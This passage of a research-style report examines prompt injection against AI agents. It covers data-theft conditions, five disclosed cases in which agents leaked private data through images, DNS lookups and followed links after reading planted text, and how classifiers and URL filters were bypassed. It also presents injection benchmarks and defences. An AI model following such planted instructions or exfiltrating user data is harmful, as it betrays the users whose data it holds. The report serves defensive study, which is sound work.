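
### The lethal trifecta

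Developers can limit the damage without settling why injections work. Willison assumes that some will succeed and describes a "lethal trifecta" of conditions an attacker would need to steal data. The agent must have access to private data, read untrusted content, and have some way to send data out.

The clinic's assistant would have all three if it could fetch medical histories, read documents that patients upload and send email. Removing any one blocks this kind of theft. If the assistant had no access to medical histories or other private data, an attacker who took control of it would have nothing to steal. If it read only text from trusted sources, the attacker's instruction would never reach it. If it had no way to send data out, it might still fetch John Doe's history, but the attacker would not receive it.

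It is hard to be sure that one of the three is missing. Email is the most obvious way to leak data, but an agent can also make a web request, load an image from an attacker's server, or show the user a link to click. A single email tool can supply the whole trifecta, since an inbox contains private messages, anyone can write to it, and the tool can send replies. Willison advises people who combine tools from different sources to avoid ever having all three together.

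Splitting the work among several agents does not remove the problem if the agents can pass data to one another. In the system Naik and colleagues built, the database agent had access to private data and untrusted text but could not send email, while the email agent could send data out but could not open the database. The orchestrator connected them, so the system as a whole could read private data, take in untrusted text and send data out. Even without the email agent, data could leak through the public table, because the database agent could write to it and the attacker could read it. Memory can create a similar risk over time if an agent saves a planted instruction in one conversation and sees private data in a later one.

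The approval that the browser agent clicked is a less obvious way for data to leave an account. The agent sent no data itself, but it gave an outside program permission to use the account. A developer who wants to block every such route therefore also has to block the agent's ability to grant access to others.

The rule applies only to data theft by prompt injection. Blocking every channel for sending data out would not prevent overreach like that in Quarkslab's demonstration, or an injection that deletes files. An agent could also leak data to an email address it invented, even if all untrusted content were removed.

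## How did data get out in the cases made public?

In the five cases in the table, which date from 2025 and 2026, researchers used planted text to extract private data from commercial agents. Each agent used access it had for its normal work, and the data left through a feature that people use every day. All five cases were demonstrations, and none of the published accounts names a victim.

| Product | What the agent could read | Where the text came in | How data could leave | Known harm | What the vendor changed |
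|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Emails, files and chats | An email | The address of an image or link | None, according to Microsoft | Patched the service by May 2025 |
| Salesforce Agentforce (SalesBleed) | Customer and sales records | A public web form | The lookup of a domain name | Researchers' test only | Closed a gap in its link filter in August 2026 |
| Grok | Name, rough location, subscription and current conversation | A web page | The address of a page Grok opened | Researchers' test only | Nothing by 19 August 2026 |
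| Claude's web-fetching tool | Memories of earlier conversations | A web page | The choice of which links to follow | Researcher's test only | Stopped the tool following links on fetched pages |
| Microsoft Copilot Cowork | Any file the user could open | An instruction file the user uploaded | Images in a message to the user | Researchers' test only | No reported fix for this route |

### EchoLeak

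Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions about a person's work. Before the model writes an answer, the software searches the person's data for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Rankiteo's *Aim Security*, a summary of press coverage, lists Outlook emails, OneDrive files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats among the data Copilot can search. Strangers can add to this data by emailing an employee.

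The security company Aim Security showed that a single email was enough to get data out through Copilot. Security researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. If Copilot retrieved the email while answering an ordinary question, the planted text entered the model's input alongside the employee's private material.

The text then made Copilot put private data into a web address. Willison (2025) describes the version with a link, which sends the data to the attacker's server when somebody clicks it. An image needs no click, because the program that displays the answer loads it automatically, sending the address and the data in it to the server that hosts the image. Zenity, another security company, places EchoLeak in a series of leaks through images that began in June 2023, when researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated one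 on Microsoft's Bing assistant.

Microsoft had defences against both the injection of instructions and the leaking of data. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral describe how the email got past a classifier meant to detect injections and then past a filter that removes links from Copilot's answers. Either defence might have stopped a cruder attack.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw became public in June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Customers didn't need to install anything because Microsoft runs the service.

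SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* makes the weaker claim that there was no evidence of malicious use. Microsoft is in the best position to know, but outsiders cannot check its records.

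Even after the patch, other researchers got the business version of Copilot to send out a password from a user's inbox in August 2026, according to Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026).

### SalesBleed

Salesforce sells software for keeping customer and sales records, and companies use its Agentforce platform to build agents that work on those records. Many of these companies also put a Salesforce contact form, called Web-to-Lead, on their websites. Whatever a visitor types into it goes straight into the customer database. The clinic would have the same arrangement if it let prospective patients register online and stored their entries where its assistant would read them.

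Zenity's researchers planted text through such a form. When an Agentforce agent processed the entry as part of its normal work, it followed the planted text and looked up company names and deal sizes. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Zenity's warning that the text could have requested anything the agent's query tool could reach, which typically includes accounts and contacts. The researchers never logged in to the target's Salesforce system, and no employee had to click anything.

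The data left through the domain name system, or DNS, which computers use to find each other. Before opening a web address, a computer has to look up the domain name, and the query can travel to a server run by the domain's owner. If the name contains data, the owner receives that data even if no page loads. Salesforce had a control called Trusted URLs that was supposed to remove links to unapproved sites from an agent's output, but Zenity's method got around it.

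Zenity reported the problem in June 2026. Salesforce finished fixing the gap in its filter on 18 August, and Zenity published its findings on 24 September.

Salesforce had built Trusted URLs in response to an earlier leak. In 2025, the company Noma Security planted text through the same kind of form and got the agent to send out customers' email addresses in an image URL. Willison explains that Salesforce's software loaded images only from approved domains, but one of these had expired and the researchers registered it. TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* dates Noma's report to 28 July and the fix, which blocked untrusted URLs, to 8 September.

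Between these two cases, Capsule Security found leaks through public forms in both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and both vendors issued patches, according to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026). So researchers planted text in Agentforce through forms at least three times in about a year.

After both ForcedLeak and SalesBleed, Salesforce blocked the route by which data had left but did not stop attackers from submitting malicious text through the form. That is understandable, because the form exists to collect text from strangers and a sales team has to read it. However, the next researcher who finds another way to get data out can use the same form to reach the agent.

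### Grok

Grok, xAI's assistant, can open web pages and run code. The security company Adversa AI prepared a page containing instructions in a form that safety filters could not read, and asked Grok to summarise it. Grok used its own tools to make the instructions readable and then followed them. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) argues that Grok trusted the text because it appeared as the output of code that Grok had just run. This would be a form of role confusion, since the text came from a stranger's page. Adversa AI did not publish a working version of the attack.

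Grok then opened a web address that contained the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and messages from the conversation. The demonstration exposed only the current conversation, according to Gridinsoft's *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History*, though Adversa's reference to leaked "chat histories" could suggest everything a person has ever typed into Grok. A single conversation can still reveal a lot if somebody has spent an hour discussing a medical problem before asking about a web page.

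The AI Downside's *Grok Can Be Tricked Into Handing Your Chat History* (2026), a post on a small anonymous site, reports that Adversa's attack succeeded in roughly 40% of about 20 attempts. Eight successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate of about 19% to 64%. Even a 19% rate would be a serious problem on a popular page, because the attacker has to plant the text only once.

Adversa told xAI about the flaw on 3 June 2026, directly and through xAI's bug-reporting programme. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, according to The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*. Adversa raised the matter again on 4 and 10 August. The attack still worked on 19 August, and Adversa published the next day.

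Adversa used the same technique to get Google's Gemini to write material that it normally refuses to write, including instructions for an incendiary weapon. But the researcher, Rony Utevsky, told The Register that the data theft did not work there, because the code Gemini runs cannot reach outside websites. Although informal, this comparison supports treating how data leaves the system as a separate problem from the injection.

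### Claude's web-fetching tool

Claude's chat app can remember facts from earlier conversations, and it has a tool for opening web pages. Anthropic had anticipated that an attacker might plant text instructing Claude to put those facts into a web address and open it. The tool therefore refused any address that Claude had composed. It accepted addresses that the user had typed or that a web search had returned. These rules applied regardless of how Claude interpreted the request.

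The tool also accepted links on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026, the researcher Ayush Paul showed that this exception was enough to leak data. dyb's *The Read-Only Lie* describes how Paul built a website for an imaginary coffee shop, with planted text that led Claude from link to link. Paul had written every address, so Claude never had to compose one. But Claude's choice of links depended on what it knew about the user, and Paul could see which ones it followed, which revealed the user's name, home city and employer.

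Anthropic had disclosed the exception in its documentation for developers, which Willison quoted in his notes from September 2025. The documentation listed links from fetched pages among the permitted addresses and warned of some remaining risk. It also advised developers not to combine the tool with sensitive data and untrusted text. Willison, an experienced critic, tested the consumer app at the time but missed the gap in the rule and concluded that the app couldn't leak data this way.

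Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem internally, and it paid no reward. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic has since fixed the problem by stopping the tool from following links on pages it has fetched. The fix makes the tool less useful, since people often want an assistant to start at one page and follow its links to others.

*The Read-Only Lie* argues that the underlying problem remains. Reading a page means sending a request, and the page's owner learns something from that request, yet developers tend to regard a tool that only reads pages as harmless. This problem affects any agent that chooses what to open. But the amount of data that can escape depends on how many choices an attacker can offer the agent, and Anthropic's change removed the ones that an attacker's own page could supply.

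### Copilot Cowork

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork carries out office tasks with the user's permissions, so it can read nearly everything the user can. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes a test in which the planted text arrived in a skill, an instruction file that people download and share. The text took up five of the file's 81 lines. PromptArmor says that a web page or a connected service would have worked as well.

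In the test, the user uploaded the file and later asked for a summary of the week's work. Cowork collected download links for recent documents, which held financial and personal data. It put those links into the addresses of images in a Teams message, which it sent to the user. When the user opened the message, Teams tried to load the images and so sent the download links to the attacker's server. The links needed no password, so the attacker could fetch the files.

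According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork asks for permission before it sends an email or posts in Teams. However, it does not ask when the recipient is the user, and users cannot change this. Such a message could still reveal data to others, even though it went only to the user, because Microsoft's programs loaded images from outside when they displayed it.

The attack worked in all five attempts, but five are too few to show how reliable it is. An attack that works 55% of the time would also succeed five times in a row in about one in 20 such tests. In the first attempts, PromptArmor let Microsoft's software choose between two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When PromptArmor itself selected Opus 4.7, the more capable of the two, the model searched more thoroughly and leaked more documents.

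The user would have had trouble noticing the leak because Cowork's record of its actions listed the Teams message but did not show the harmful part of its content. Cowork can also run tasks on a schedule, and a weekly summary is a likely task to schedule, so the leak could repeat with nobody watching.

PromptArmor calls this a risk in the product's design rather than a single bug, and its account mentions no fix from Microsoft. It suggests that administrators block file downloads. People could then view the affected files only in a browser, not in Microsoft's Office programs, which many companies would find hard to accept. PromptArmor also found a separate flaw that let an attacker run commands in Cowork's restricted environment. Its *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes this flaw in the past tense.

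### Ordinary features as exits

In these five cases, the data left through images, opened pages, followed links and a name lookup. Each sends a request to an outside server, and whoever runs that server can read the request.

Sometimes a program other than the agent makes the request that sends the data out. In the Cowork test, Teams made it when the user opened the message, and in the image version of EchoLeak, the program that displayed the answer made it. A harness that checks each tool call for outside destinations could approve every call and still miss the leak, because the last step happens in another program that treats the agent's text as safe.

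A small channel can also cause a large leak. Web addresses are short, but the Cowork test used one to get whole documents out. The address contained links to the documents, which Microsoft's servers then supplied.

In several other cases, data left through a destination that the vendor had approved. Willison's list includes three:

- The email program Superhuman, asked to summarise recent mail, passed the contents of dozens of sensitive messages to an attacker's Google Form. Superhuman allowed images from the Google domain that hosts such forms.
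- Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an office agent, could contact only a short list of domains. Anthropic's own was among them, and planted text had the agent upload files there into an attacker's account.
- Google's programming tool Antigravity also had a list of approved domains, which by default included a public service that records any request sent to it.

Superhuman treated the report as urgent and issued a fix. Google was slower to regard such leaks as bugs. It told one researcher that a leak through images in Antigravity was intended behaviour. Its page for bug reporters listed data theft through prompt injection as a known issue that Google was working on, so new reports earned no reward.

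Agents are much more useful when they can display pictures, open links or load outside pages. Vendors have therefore tended to remove the particular route a researcher found, as Anthropic and Salesforce did, and keep the feature where they can.

### Planted text on live websites

The five cases show that planted text can be used to steal data from commercial products, but not whether criminals are doing this. Two reports from April 2026 describe searches of the public web for evidence that they are.

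Google searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. It first used software to find pages with phrases typical of prompt injections. Most of these pages were articles about prompt injection, so Google then used Gemini to assess whether the text was out of place on its page, and people reviewed the results.

Most of the genuine injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance on how to summarise a page, or requests that AI systems stay away. A few tried to delete files. Only a small number aimed to steal data, and these were crude. The one example of attempted data theft that Google shows appears to be a website owner's experiment. Google found no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet adopted them at scale.

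Google also found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it didn't say how many pages were involved.

Forcepoint, a security company, published ten examples from live websites in the same week. Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, describes each one. Grouped by aim, they look like this:

| Aim | Number of sites |
|---|---|
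| Change what the agent writes or where it sends users | 3 |
| Stop the agent from answering | 2 |
| Obtain a payment or donation | 2 |
| Delete files | 1 |
| Open a site's administration page | 1 |
| Obtain a secret key | 1 |

Only one of the ten injections sought data, and it may have been part of an exercise, because its text also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking contest. Sewani concludes that attackers are actively using these injections as weapons. That is a fair description of the two that sought money, one of which specified a payment of $5,000, but it is less convincing for a page meant to make an agent write a poem instead of answering. Sewani doesn't name anyone who lost money or data.

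Two other reports from 2026 also concern money or deception more than data. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July the company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments. Earlier that year, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, found a scam page with text meant to make an AI reviewer approve its advertisement.

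These searches could miss many attacks. Google's search covered mostly static pages from the English-speaking web and excluded most social media and everything behind a login. It might well have missed all five of the cases above. The planted text arrived by email in EchoLeak, through a form in SalesBleed and in an uploaded file in the Cowork test. Adversa's page hid its instructions from filters, and Paul's website showed the planted text only to Claude. Finding few attacks on the public web is therefore weak evidence that they are rare in inboxes and customer databases, where an attacker can choose the victim.

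### Tools for sale

Criminals have started to sell tools for these attacks. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in late July 2026, describes advertisements for them on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. The tools produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages that contain hidden instructions, and the sellers also plan to put such instructions in online advertisements. Unlike most of the pages Google found, several of Proofpoint's examples target data, such as spreadsheets and stored passwords.

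Calendar invitations may be the most worrying of these. In Proofpoint's example, the invitation appeared in the victim's calendar before the victim accepted it. An assistant that summarises the day's meetings could then read the planted text even if the victim had opened nothing.

Proofpoint calls the methods "still experimental" and doubts that an agent would process the hidden text in one of the PDF files as the seller intended. It hasn't seen criminals use hidden text in emails regularly or on a large scale, and explains that they have little reason to change because deceiving people still works well.

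The news coverage of the tools in August is one body of evidence, not several independent discoveries, because Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, credits Proofpoint's research. An advertisement shows only that somebody hopes to sell a tool, not that the tool works or that a buyer has stolen anything with it.

### Thefts confirmed

None of these reports identifies a person or company that lost data to planted text. The OECD's entry on the Capsule Security findings, which was written with the help of software, states that the flaws "were exploited in practice", but the only events it describes are researchers' discovery of them and two patches.

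Such thefts could also go unnoticed. The agent uses the victim's own access, so its requests for data look like normal work, and the outgoing request may look like a picture loading. In the Cowork test, even a user who checked the agent's record would not have seen the leak. The lack of confirmed victims could therefore mean either that criminals have barely begun or that nobody has caught them. Proofpoint's findings make the first explanation somewhat more likely.

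In a confirmed case from June 2026, attackers abused an AI agent without planting any text. Meta had connected a support chatbot to the process for recovering Instagram accounts. Attackers gave the chatbot the username of a well-known account and asked it to link the account to a new email address. It did, which let them take over the account. Willison doubted the story until several sources verified it, and he thinks it hardly counts as prompt injection. The attackers simply asked, as Quarkslab's researchers did when they requested another patient's history, and the software behind the chatbot did not check whether the account was theirs.

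## How well do current models and filters resist injected instructions?

In a test of prompt injection, the tester gives an agent a user's task, such as summarising a document that John Doe has uploaded to a clinic's website. The tester also plants a conflicting goal in the document, such as emailing Doe's medical history to a stranger. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent achieves the planted goal.

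The measured success rate of injection attacks depends on who wrote the planted text, how many tries they had and what the tester counted as success. For example, an agent might propose sending an email that the harness then refuses to send. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action takes effect, and records proposed actions separately.

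### AgentDojo

AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich released in 2024, is a widely used test bed for injection attacks on AI agents. It simulates an office suite, a team chat, a bank and a travel service, each with working tools and made-up data. The original version combined 97 user tasks with planted attacker goals to make 629 attack cases. Ordinary code checks the outcome, for example by looking for a payment to the attacker in the simulated bank's records, so no language model has to judge whether the attack worked.

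AgentDojo also measures usefulness, because an agent that refused every task would resist every attack. Its "utility under attack" is the share of attack cases in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker.

Anthropic now tests its new models on a benchmark other than AgentDojo, and recent AgentDojo scores seem to come mainly from papers on defences. Zhang and colleagues tested three models with existing defences. Attacks still succeeded against the best of these in an average of 1.54% to 7.26% of cases, depending on the model. No attacks succeeded against the researchers' own defence, AgentSentry. At least two other defences have also reached 0% on AgentDojo's standard attacks, so the benchmark can no longer show which of them is best.

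### Fixed and adaptive attacks

The standard attacks are templates that anyone can download, so a developer can train a model or a filter to recognise them without making it better at resisting new wording. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that many defences stop nearly all attacks that openly order the model to disregard its instructions, but offer limited protection against text that reads like a routine part of the user's work.

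An adaptive attacker revises the injected text after each failure until a version works. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues used this approach to break most of the published defences they tested. Nasr and colleagues later adapted the method to test defences for agents. The attacker knew the defence and the user's task, and could watch the agent's inputs and outputs. Defences that had done well against fixed attacks let through between 29.5% and 82.0% of the adaptive attacks.

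Few real attackers would know that much, as He and colleagues acknowledge, so these figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast.

### Results for recent models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, includes results from both kinds of test. The fixed test is a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan created with British and American government institutes and several model developers. Gray Swan holds public contests in which people write injections against leading models. For the benchmark, it selected 1,804 attacks from these contests that worked well across different models. They cover 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses other tools or controls a computer through its screen. Each attack aims to make the agent do irreversible harm, such as sending out private data, destroying files or making a payment.

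The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of tries.

| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 tries, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic left out models that contestants had attacked directly, because attacks tailored to a model tend to work better on it.

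The conditions still differed somewhat between companies. Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous requests handed 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as they would in Anthropic's products. This doesn't seem to have affected the result, since attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 handled and in four of the other 5,471. Gray Swan tested other companies' models through those companies' public services, which may have had extra safeguards.

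A model's score can also change when the benchmark grows. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 tries. The figure for the same model was 4.8% in Anthropic's later card, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The handover to Opus 4.8 was also new in that card, so the extra attacks may not explain the whole increase.

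For its adaptive test, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through search, reinforcement learning and some human advice. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. It then ran Shade unchanged against newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 tries at each. All four models had reasoning switched on. A try succeeded if the model followed the planted instruction. The last two columns show the results when Anthropic also screened incoming text with classifiers it calls probes.

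| Model | Successful tries | Scenarios broken | Successful tries, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on the fixed benchmark, but Shade succeeded more than three times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Opus 5. A developer who chose between them by the benchmark would therefore pick the model that is weaker against Shade. Sonnet 5, Anthropic's mid-range model, did best by a wide margin.

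On the fixed benchmark's coding scenarios, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.3% of the time after 15 tries. It is partly unfair to compare this with the 31 out of 40 scenarios that Shade broke, because Shade had many more tries and had trained on the scenarios themselves. Anthropic points out that a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up and is more likely to be noticed with every try. But Shade had trained only against older models, so an attacker trained against Fable 5.1 itself might do better.

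Agents that control a screen are more vulnerable on the fixed benchmark. The attack success rate against Fable 5.1 when it controlled a screen was 4.1% after 15 tries, compared with 0.0% for agents using ordinary tools.

Browser agents have become much better at resisting injected instructions, at least with Anthropic's safeguards. The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios are a fair sample, that result is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%. According to Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, browser attacks developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, still succeed against newer models that lack additional safeguards.

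Reported success rates also depend on what the tester counts. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an attacker 100 attempts in each environment and reported the percentage of attacks that worked, so a rate of 1% could mean that one attack worked in every environment.

OpenAI's results show that GPT-6 Sol resists injected instructions better when a user types them than when they are in text that the agent reads. OpenAI reported in October that the model scored 99.99% for robustness against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). This suggests that about 3 in 100 indirect attacks succeeded.

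Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar gap. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that few direct attacks succeeded in OpenAI's tests, but attacks through tools and outside content worked more often. The security company NeuralTrust reports that the model scored 1.000 for robustness on connectors (ready-made links to other services) and 0.910 on function calls. OpenAI and Anthropic used different attacks and scenarios, so we can't use these scores to rank one company's models against the other's.

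Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test, although it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some cases. The figures above don't cover Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November, or Google's newest models, the Gemini 4 series. A predecessor's results are an unreliable guide to how a new model will do, since Fable 5.1 was newer than Opus 5 and did worse against Shade.

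### Repeated tries

A low success rate per try can still add up to a high risk. If one try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

`1 − (1 − p)^k`

If tries are independent, an attacker with a 1% chance of success per try has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, about 50% in 69 and about 63% in 100. At 0.1% per try, the attacker needs about 1,000 tries to reach 63%. GPT-6 Sol's score implies a 2.87% success rate per indirect attack, which would give an attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 24 tries.

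In practice, attempts are often not independent. The table compares the formula's predictions with Gray Swan's results for an older model, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Tries against Claude Opus 4.5 | Measured | Formula, using 4.7% per try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula overestimates attackers' success here, probably because some targets are much harder than others. Suppose an attack works half the time on one agent in ten and never on the other nine. The average success rate is 5% per try, so the formula predicts a 99% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. But an attacker who picks one of the ten agents at random has only a 10% chance of ever succeeding against it.

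Shade's results fit this explanation. At 9.26% per try, 200 independent tries would almost certainly succeed at least once in every scenario, yet all 200 failed in nine of the 40. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 when it controlled a screen. A single try succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th try. If the tries were independent, it would have reached 95% after 15.

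The formula can also underestimate the danger, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on later tries than on the first.

An attacker can also reach many victims with the same text, for example by sending one email to 1,000 people whose agents summarise their inboxes. At a 1% success rate per agent, the average number of thefts is ten, whether or not the results are independent. But if success depends largely on the wording, most emails will yield nothing and an occasional one will work on hundreds of agents.

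### Training a model to rank instructions

OpenAI's Model Spec gives text from tools no authority by default, but a model has to learn to respect that ranking. OpenAI researchers published one way of teaching it in 2024. For indirect injections, it works roughly like this:

1. The researchers take an ordinary task and record the model's normal answer.
2. They insert an instruction into the material the model reads, such as a web page.
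3. They train the model to give the original answer anyway, as though the instruction weren't there.

Other training examples split a harmless request between the system message and the user's message. These teach the model to combine instructions that don't conflict instead of ignoring the lower-ranking one.

This training adds no extra step when the agent runs, so using it takes little extra compute. GPT-6 Sol's 99.99% score for direct attacks measures how well it ranks instructions, according to Cross, though a model's score also reflects the rest of its training.

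The loss of usefulness is harder to measure. People sometimes want an agent to follow instructions in a document, such as the items on a to-do list. A model that has learned to ignore all instructions in documents would fail at this. If the model makes exceptions, an attacker can write instructions that resemble them.

The main weakness is that the ranking is still a learned habit. Because of role confusion, planted text that sounds like the user can gain some of the user's authority. He and colleagues argue more generally that training on known attacks teaches a model to recognise the style of those attacks, which an attacker can change.

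### Screening incoming text

A second model, called a classifier, can check text before the agent acts on it. When a tool returns a web page or an email, the harness passes the text to the classifier, which estimates how likely it is to contain an injection. If the estimate is above a threshold, the harness can remove the text, warn the agent or stop the task.

Anthropic's probes operate at this point. Claude Code's default permission mode combines them with another classifier, which can block a dangerous tool call before it runs. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both layers independently. If each missed 10% of attacks and their mistakes were unrelated, 1% would get through. The share would be higher if the same disguise fooled both, as it might when planted text presents a theft as a normal part of the user's job.

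The probes cut Shade's successful tries on Fable 5.1 by 78%, but they reduced the number of scenarios that Shade broke at least once by only 42%, from 31 to 18. The probes therefore help most against an attacker who can make only a few tries. In the screen-control test of Opus 4.6, safeguards lowered the success rate after 200 tries from 78.6% to 57.1%, according to VentureBeat.

Against Sonnet 5 with reasoning switched off, Shade succeeded in 0.15% of tries without probes and 0.20% with them. That is about 12 and 16 successes in 8,000 tries, so the increase could easily be chance.

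Classifiers make agents less useful by raising false alarms, which can outnumber real attacks because most documents are harmless. For example, if one document in 10,000 contains an injection, a classifier that catches 90% of injections and flags 1% of harmless documents would probably catch the injection but also raise about 100 false alarms. If each alarm stopped the agent, users would soon want to turn the classifier off. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more attacks.

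The text alone also can't always show whether an instruction is malicious. A colleague and a thief could use identical wording to ask for a report to be sent to an auditor. In an example from He and colleagues, planted text presents the theft of a company's messages as part of a routine for new employees. The text contains no obvious sign of an attack and got past a published detector. The EchoLeak email also got past Microsoft's classifier.

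### Testing what caused a call

AttriGuard and AgentSentry test whether the agent would make the same tool call if the outside text had less influence. If it would, the call probably came from the user's request; otherwise, the outside text probably caused it.

Suppose John Doe asks the clinic's assistant to summarise an uploaded document and email the summary to his specialist, whose address he gives. The document contains a planted instruction to send his medical history to a stranger, and the assistant proposes that email. AttriGuard then proceeds as follows:

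1. It holds the proposed call before any software runs it.
2. It makes several versions of the document that keep the information but weaken anything that could act as a command. Some versions are weaker than others, because light editing may leave a hidden command intact and heavy editing may remove facts the agent needs.
3. It runs the model again from the same point, with the same record of earlier steps but the weakened text. Without that shared record, the second run might choose a different route for harmless reasons.
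4. It compares the new calls with the proposed one by meaning, since a model may word the same email differently each time.

The email to the specialist should appear again because John Doe asked for it, but the email to the stranger should not, so AttriGuard blocks it. He et al. chose this test instead of asking the agent to explain its call because an agent under an attacker's control may invent an innocent reason.

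AttriGuard stopped every fixed attack in tests with four models on AgentDojo and a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench. With it, the agents completed about 3% fewer ordinary tasks and used about twice as many tokens. CaMeL, a design that plans the agent's actions before it reads any outside data, also stopped every fixed attack, but it reduced usefulness by about 20% and used five times as many tokens.

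When the attacker knew about AttriGuard and could adapt to it, 6.6% of attacks succeeded on Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% for the best competing defence in the same kind of test. He et al. acknowledge that AttriGuard gives no guarantee, because the agent still reads the attacker's text while it plans.

AgentSentry is meant to detect multi-step attacks, where an agent reads planted text early and acts on it much later. Each time a tool returns something, AgentSentry saves the agent's state and runs the next step again under four conditions, which vary the user's message and the outside text. None of these runs can send or change anything. AgentSentry then combines the results from several neighbouring steps to detect influence that builds gradually.

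When AgentSentry detects that a tool call depends on the outside text, it removes the instructions from that text, keeps the facts and has the agent revise its action. This lets the user's task continue, whereas many other defences would stop it.

Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSentry on AgentDojo with three models and three kinds of attack. No attack succeeded, and the agents completed an average of 76.10% of the users' tasks under attack. With the best earlier defence for each model, that share was 1.84 to 7.60 percentage points lower. AgentSentry raised false alarms in 2.06% to 5.15% of harmless cases, which would match two to five of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. It assumes tools and their schemas are trustworthy, so it does not cover malicious tool descriptions like those in *Les Dissonances*.

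Tests of cause have more trouble when the user lets a document decide something important. For example, John Doe might ask the assistant to send his history to the specialist named in a referral letter, but the letter is forged and contains the attacker's address. The agent needs an address to complete the task, so the call would probably survive a second run. He et al. exclude such cases, in which the user has authorised outside text to fully determine what the attacker wants to control.

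These tests also don't check whether the user is entitled to the data. If the assistant invents patient number 2 without influence from a document, it may well invent the same number in the second run, and AttriGuard would let the call through.

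## Can a system be built so that injected text cannot send data out?

Training and filters make a model less likely to follow planted text, but some attempts still succeed. Another approach is to assume this will happen and use ordinary software to limit what the model can do afterwards. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) quotes the security organisation OWASP, which advises developers to build systems so that "when the model is fooled—and it will be—nothing important breaks".

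A system can be designed to block certain leaks however an attacker words the injected text, but this also rules out some useful work. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 researchers that describes several such designs, all of which deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks.

### The Rule of Two

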